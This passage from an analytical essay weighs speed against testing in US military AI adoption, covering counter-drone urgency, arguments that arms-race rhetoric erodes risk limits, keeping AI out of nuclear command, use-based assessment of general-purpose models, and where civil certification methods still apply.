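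Defence against drones is probably the best example for this argument, since drone tactics change quickly and a base without a working defence is already in danger. Hegseth issued a directive in October to speed up this work. A spokesperson said the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

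A simple calculation shows how much speed can matter against an enemy who adapts. Suppose the enemy needs ten weeks after each software fix to find a new way to stop the supply trucks. Every mission then meets the new countermeasure until the next fix arrives. As before, the trucks fail on 1 per cent of ordinary missions and 80 per cent of missions under the countermeasure. If the army takes *k* weeks to produce each fix, the average failure rate is

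(10 × 1% + k × 80%) / (10 + k)

This comes to 8.2 per cent if a fix takes one week, 14.2 per cent if it takes two and 40.5 per cent if it takes ten. If the second week were spent on extra testing, the delay would be worthwhile only if the testing caught faults that would otherwise raise the trucks' ordinary failure rate from 1 per cent to more than about 7.6 per cent. Courtney reports that it routinely takes three to six months or longer just to authorise software to run on a military network. With delays that long, the trucks would have a working defence less than half the time.

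But the calculation treats all failures alike, even though a dead pedestrian is worse than a late food delivery. It also assumes that the enemy finds countermeasures within weeks, which is plausible for drones but not for software that schedules engine repairs. Hegseth's strategy makes neither distinction and gives no evidence that moving slowly is the greater risk for every kind of AI.

Testing may not be the main cause of delay, either. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and suggested that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery. If a programme is late because its recogniser does not work yet, cutting the tests will leave soldiers to discover the problem.

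### The case that urgency erodes safety limits

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an AI arms race is weakening long-established limits on risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They point out that engineers developed modern risk analysis for nuclear technology during the Cold War, when the United States was in an actual arms race.

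Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should kill no more than about 100 people per million each year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and public institutions should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and AI safety organisations now do both for military AI, and justify lower standards by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

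Khlaaf and Myers West say this happens partly because familiar words have changed meaning. Traditionally, officials set a limit on risk, and a safety case must then show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind, in its framework for advanced models, instead used safety cases to help set the targets. "Red-teaming" now often means probing a model for harmful answers, with no stated use and no agreed limit on harm. An official who recognises the terms might approve a system that meets no established safety standard. They also fear that low military standards will spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy.

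Some later events fit Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, including the Pentagon's description of testing as a possible "blocker" and the cuts to the operational test office. The September software instruction counts against it by adding duties to set benchmarks and monitor AI in use. Khlaaf and Myers West show changes in language and procedure, but they do not measure whether accidents have become more common. Their doubts about what AI models can do quickly became outdated, although their argument about who sets the limits does not depend on those doubts.

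They also report Starr's observation that military organisations give more weight to the group's survival than to the risk to each individual. A higher risk limit in wartime is therefore not in itself a sign that safety standards are eroding. Someone accountable to the public could set one openly, for a particular use and period. The January strategy directs officials to accept more risk without specifying how much, and on this point Khlaaf and Myers West have the better argument.

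### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Leveson's argument about nuclear command is narrower and harder to answer. It concerns the sensors, communications and procedures leaders would use to detect an attack and control nuclear weapons. In the 50 years before she wrote, there were a few false alarms, but none led to a loss. She credits this mainly to conservative engineering, with simple designs and no software in the most critical functions. She would prohibit AI in these systems because she thinks engineers cannot justify enough trust in it, now or in the foreseeable future. She adds that people almost always choose AI because it is "sexy", not because they need it.

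The clean record is weak evidence of safety. By the formula for clean test runs, 50 years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above about 6 per cent. An intolerable risk of 1 per cent a year would still leave a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe.

Yet this strengthens Leveson's conclusion. If neither testing nor experience can show that such a system is safe enough, confidence has to come from a design that engineers fully understand, and they do not fully understand neural networks. The case for speed is also weakest here, because a software update cannot undo a mistaken launch.

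The best reply is probably that AI could help officers recognise a false alarm when they have only minutes to decide. But officers may stop questioning a tool that is nearly always right, and the Patriot crews in Iraq had little time or training to question theirs. Leveson concedes that the military cannot keep software out of critical functions forever, but she does not accept that as a reason to add AI. She wants simpler systems and better hazard analysis to compensate.

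### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Nobody can collect enough nuclear failures to compare designs, so that decision has to rest on engineering arguments. For other systems, the Pentagon could collect evidence on several questions:

- How soon do enemies find countermeasures? If they take weeks, the case for fast updates is strong. If they take years, there is time for full testing.
- How much of a programme's delay comes from testing? Cutting a two-month test will do little for a programme that is three years late for other reasons.
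- Do fast-track systems have more serious faults per mission than similar systems that went through full testing?
- How many casualties would a system have prevented if the army had fielded it earlier?
- Are officials accepting higher risks, or accepting them on weaker evidence, than they did for similar hazards five years ago? If so, that would support Khlaaf and Myers West.

The services already hold some of this information in test reports, casualty records and signed risk acceptances. Comparing fast-track with ordinary systems would need care, because programmes may choose the fast track for their simplest equipment. The evidence will probably support speed for some systems and caution for others, and a single rule for all military AI would not allow for that difference.

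### Models with no single purpose

Medical approvals and safety cases both depend on a stated use, which general-purpose language models do not have. An expert quoted by Good Morning America (2026) said that image software in about 2019 could count 20 people in a drone photograph. The expert said a current model can also point out that nobody was there the day before, describe the weapons and vehicle nearby, and almost write the first draft of an intelligence report.

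The Department of War plans to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian staff through a service called GenAI.mil. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano mention plans to run commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Another project, Agent Network, would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

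Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess whether a general-purpose AI model is safe overall. Aviation regulators certify particular designs against particular rules, and no single test covers every type of vehicle. Similarly, a model's high score on puzzles is little evidence that it can translate an intercepted message correctly.

The obvious repair is to analyse each use separately. The same model might need very different evidence for three jobs:

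| Use | Serious error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising supply requests | A unit gets too little water | Comparison with clerks' summaries |
| Translating intercepted messages | A joke becomes a threat | Checks by fluent speakers of each dialect |
| Proposing targets | A strike kills civilians | Tests of the whole process, including the people who approve targets and an active enemy |

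Once the Pentagon has named a use, most civil methods work again. Engineers can list hazards, set a limit on errors, choose a fallback and write a safety case. In the 2026 defence act, Congress similarly required the Pentagon to set the level of assessment by "ultimate use case-based risk". According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. New models come out many times a year, so the first assessments may cover models the Pentagon has already replaced.

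The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A tool that 40 people use to choose targets might therefore be exempt from the assessment that a writing aid for 5,000 clerks would need, even though the rule is based on risk.

Analysis by use also cannot cover uses that nobody has reported. The department had listed 378 uses of AI by February, but three million people with access to a chatbot will find many more. Some uses will change gradually. An analyst might first ask for a summary of reports about a village, then ask which houses look suspicious, and end up with something close to a target list.

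Errors can also build up when the output of one use feeds another. A model might translate a message, summarise it and then propose an action. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86 per cent of the time. A check by the same model may not help much, because the model could repeat its original mistake. A weakness in the model, or an attack on its supplier, could affect every use at once.

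Model updates add to the work. If 100 approved uses depended on one model, and each took a tester five working days to recheck, the department would need about 24 full-time testers to finish within a month of each release. A department of that size can afford them, but its responsible AI division is far too small to do the work.

The department can reduce the problem by giving people narrower tools. A translation tool, for example, could accept only messages and return only translations, with no access to maps or weapons. Managers could check a sample of requests to the general chatbot for uses that need their own analysis. Testers would still have to examine the underlying model for weaknesses that all the tools share.

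### Where civil methods still fit

Many military systems work much like civil ones. Software that predicts when an aircraft engine will need repair has one purpose, is not meant to hurt anyone, and rarely faces an enemy in peacetime. If it fails, mechanics can go back to their usual inspection schedule. When they open the engine, they also find out whether the prediction was right.

Suppose mechanics inspect 1,000 engines on the normal schedule and find cracks in 20. The software had flagged 18 of those. It caught 90 per cent of the cracked engines, but with so few cases its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The service should keep the normal inspections until it has more data, and collecting that data puts nobody at extra risk.

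Courtney would give such systems a quicker review than weapons. If one service had already certified a model for maintenance, logistics or intelligence analysis, another could review the evidence and decide within 15 days. At present, if the Air Force certified a model that monitors aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy would repeat the whole evaluation. A 15-day review could save months, although the Navy would still need to test the model on its own turbines. Intelligence analysis seems a poor fit for the quicker review, because an error there can lead directly to a strike on the wrong building.

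The comparison also works well for peacetime flight. A military transport aircraft uses the same airports and flies in the same weather as an airliner, so the FAA's and EASA's requirements for data, testing and backups are relevant with few changes. The comparison with civil industry holds for the supply truck too, while it carries food between bases at home.

The comparison with civil industry is weaker in wartime, even for logistics and maintenance software. Logistics software trained on peacetime orders may badly underestimate how much ammunition a brigade needs in combat, and an enemy could ground a squadron by corrupting its maintenance data. The services should therefore protect the data from the start and practise working without the software, so that mechanics and supply clerks can still do their jobs if it fails.
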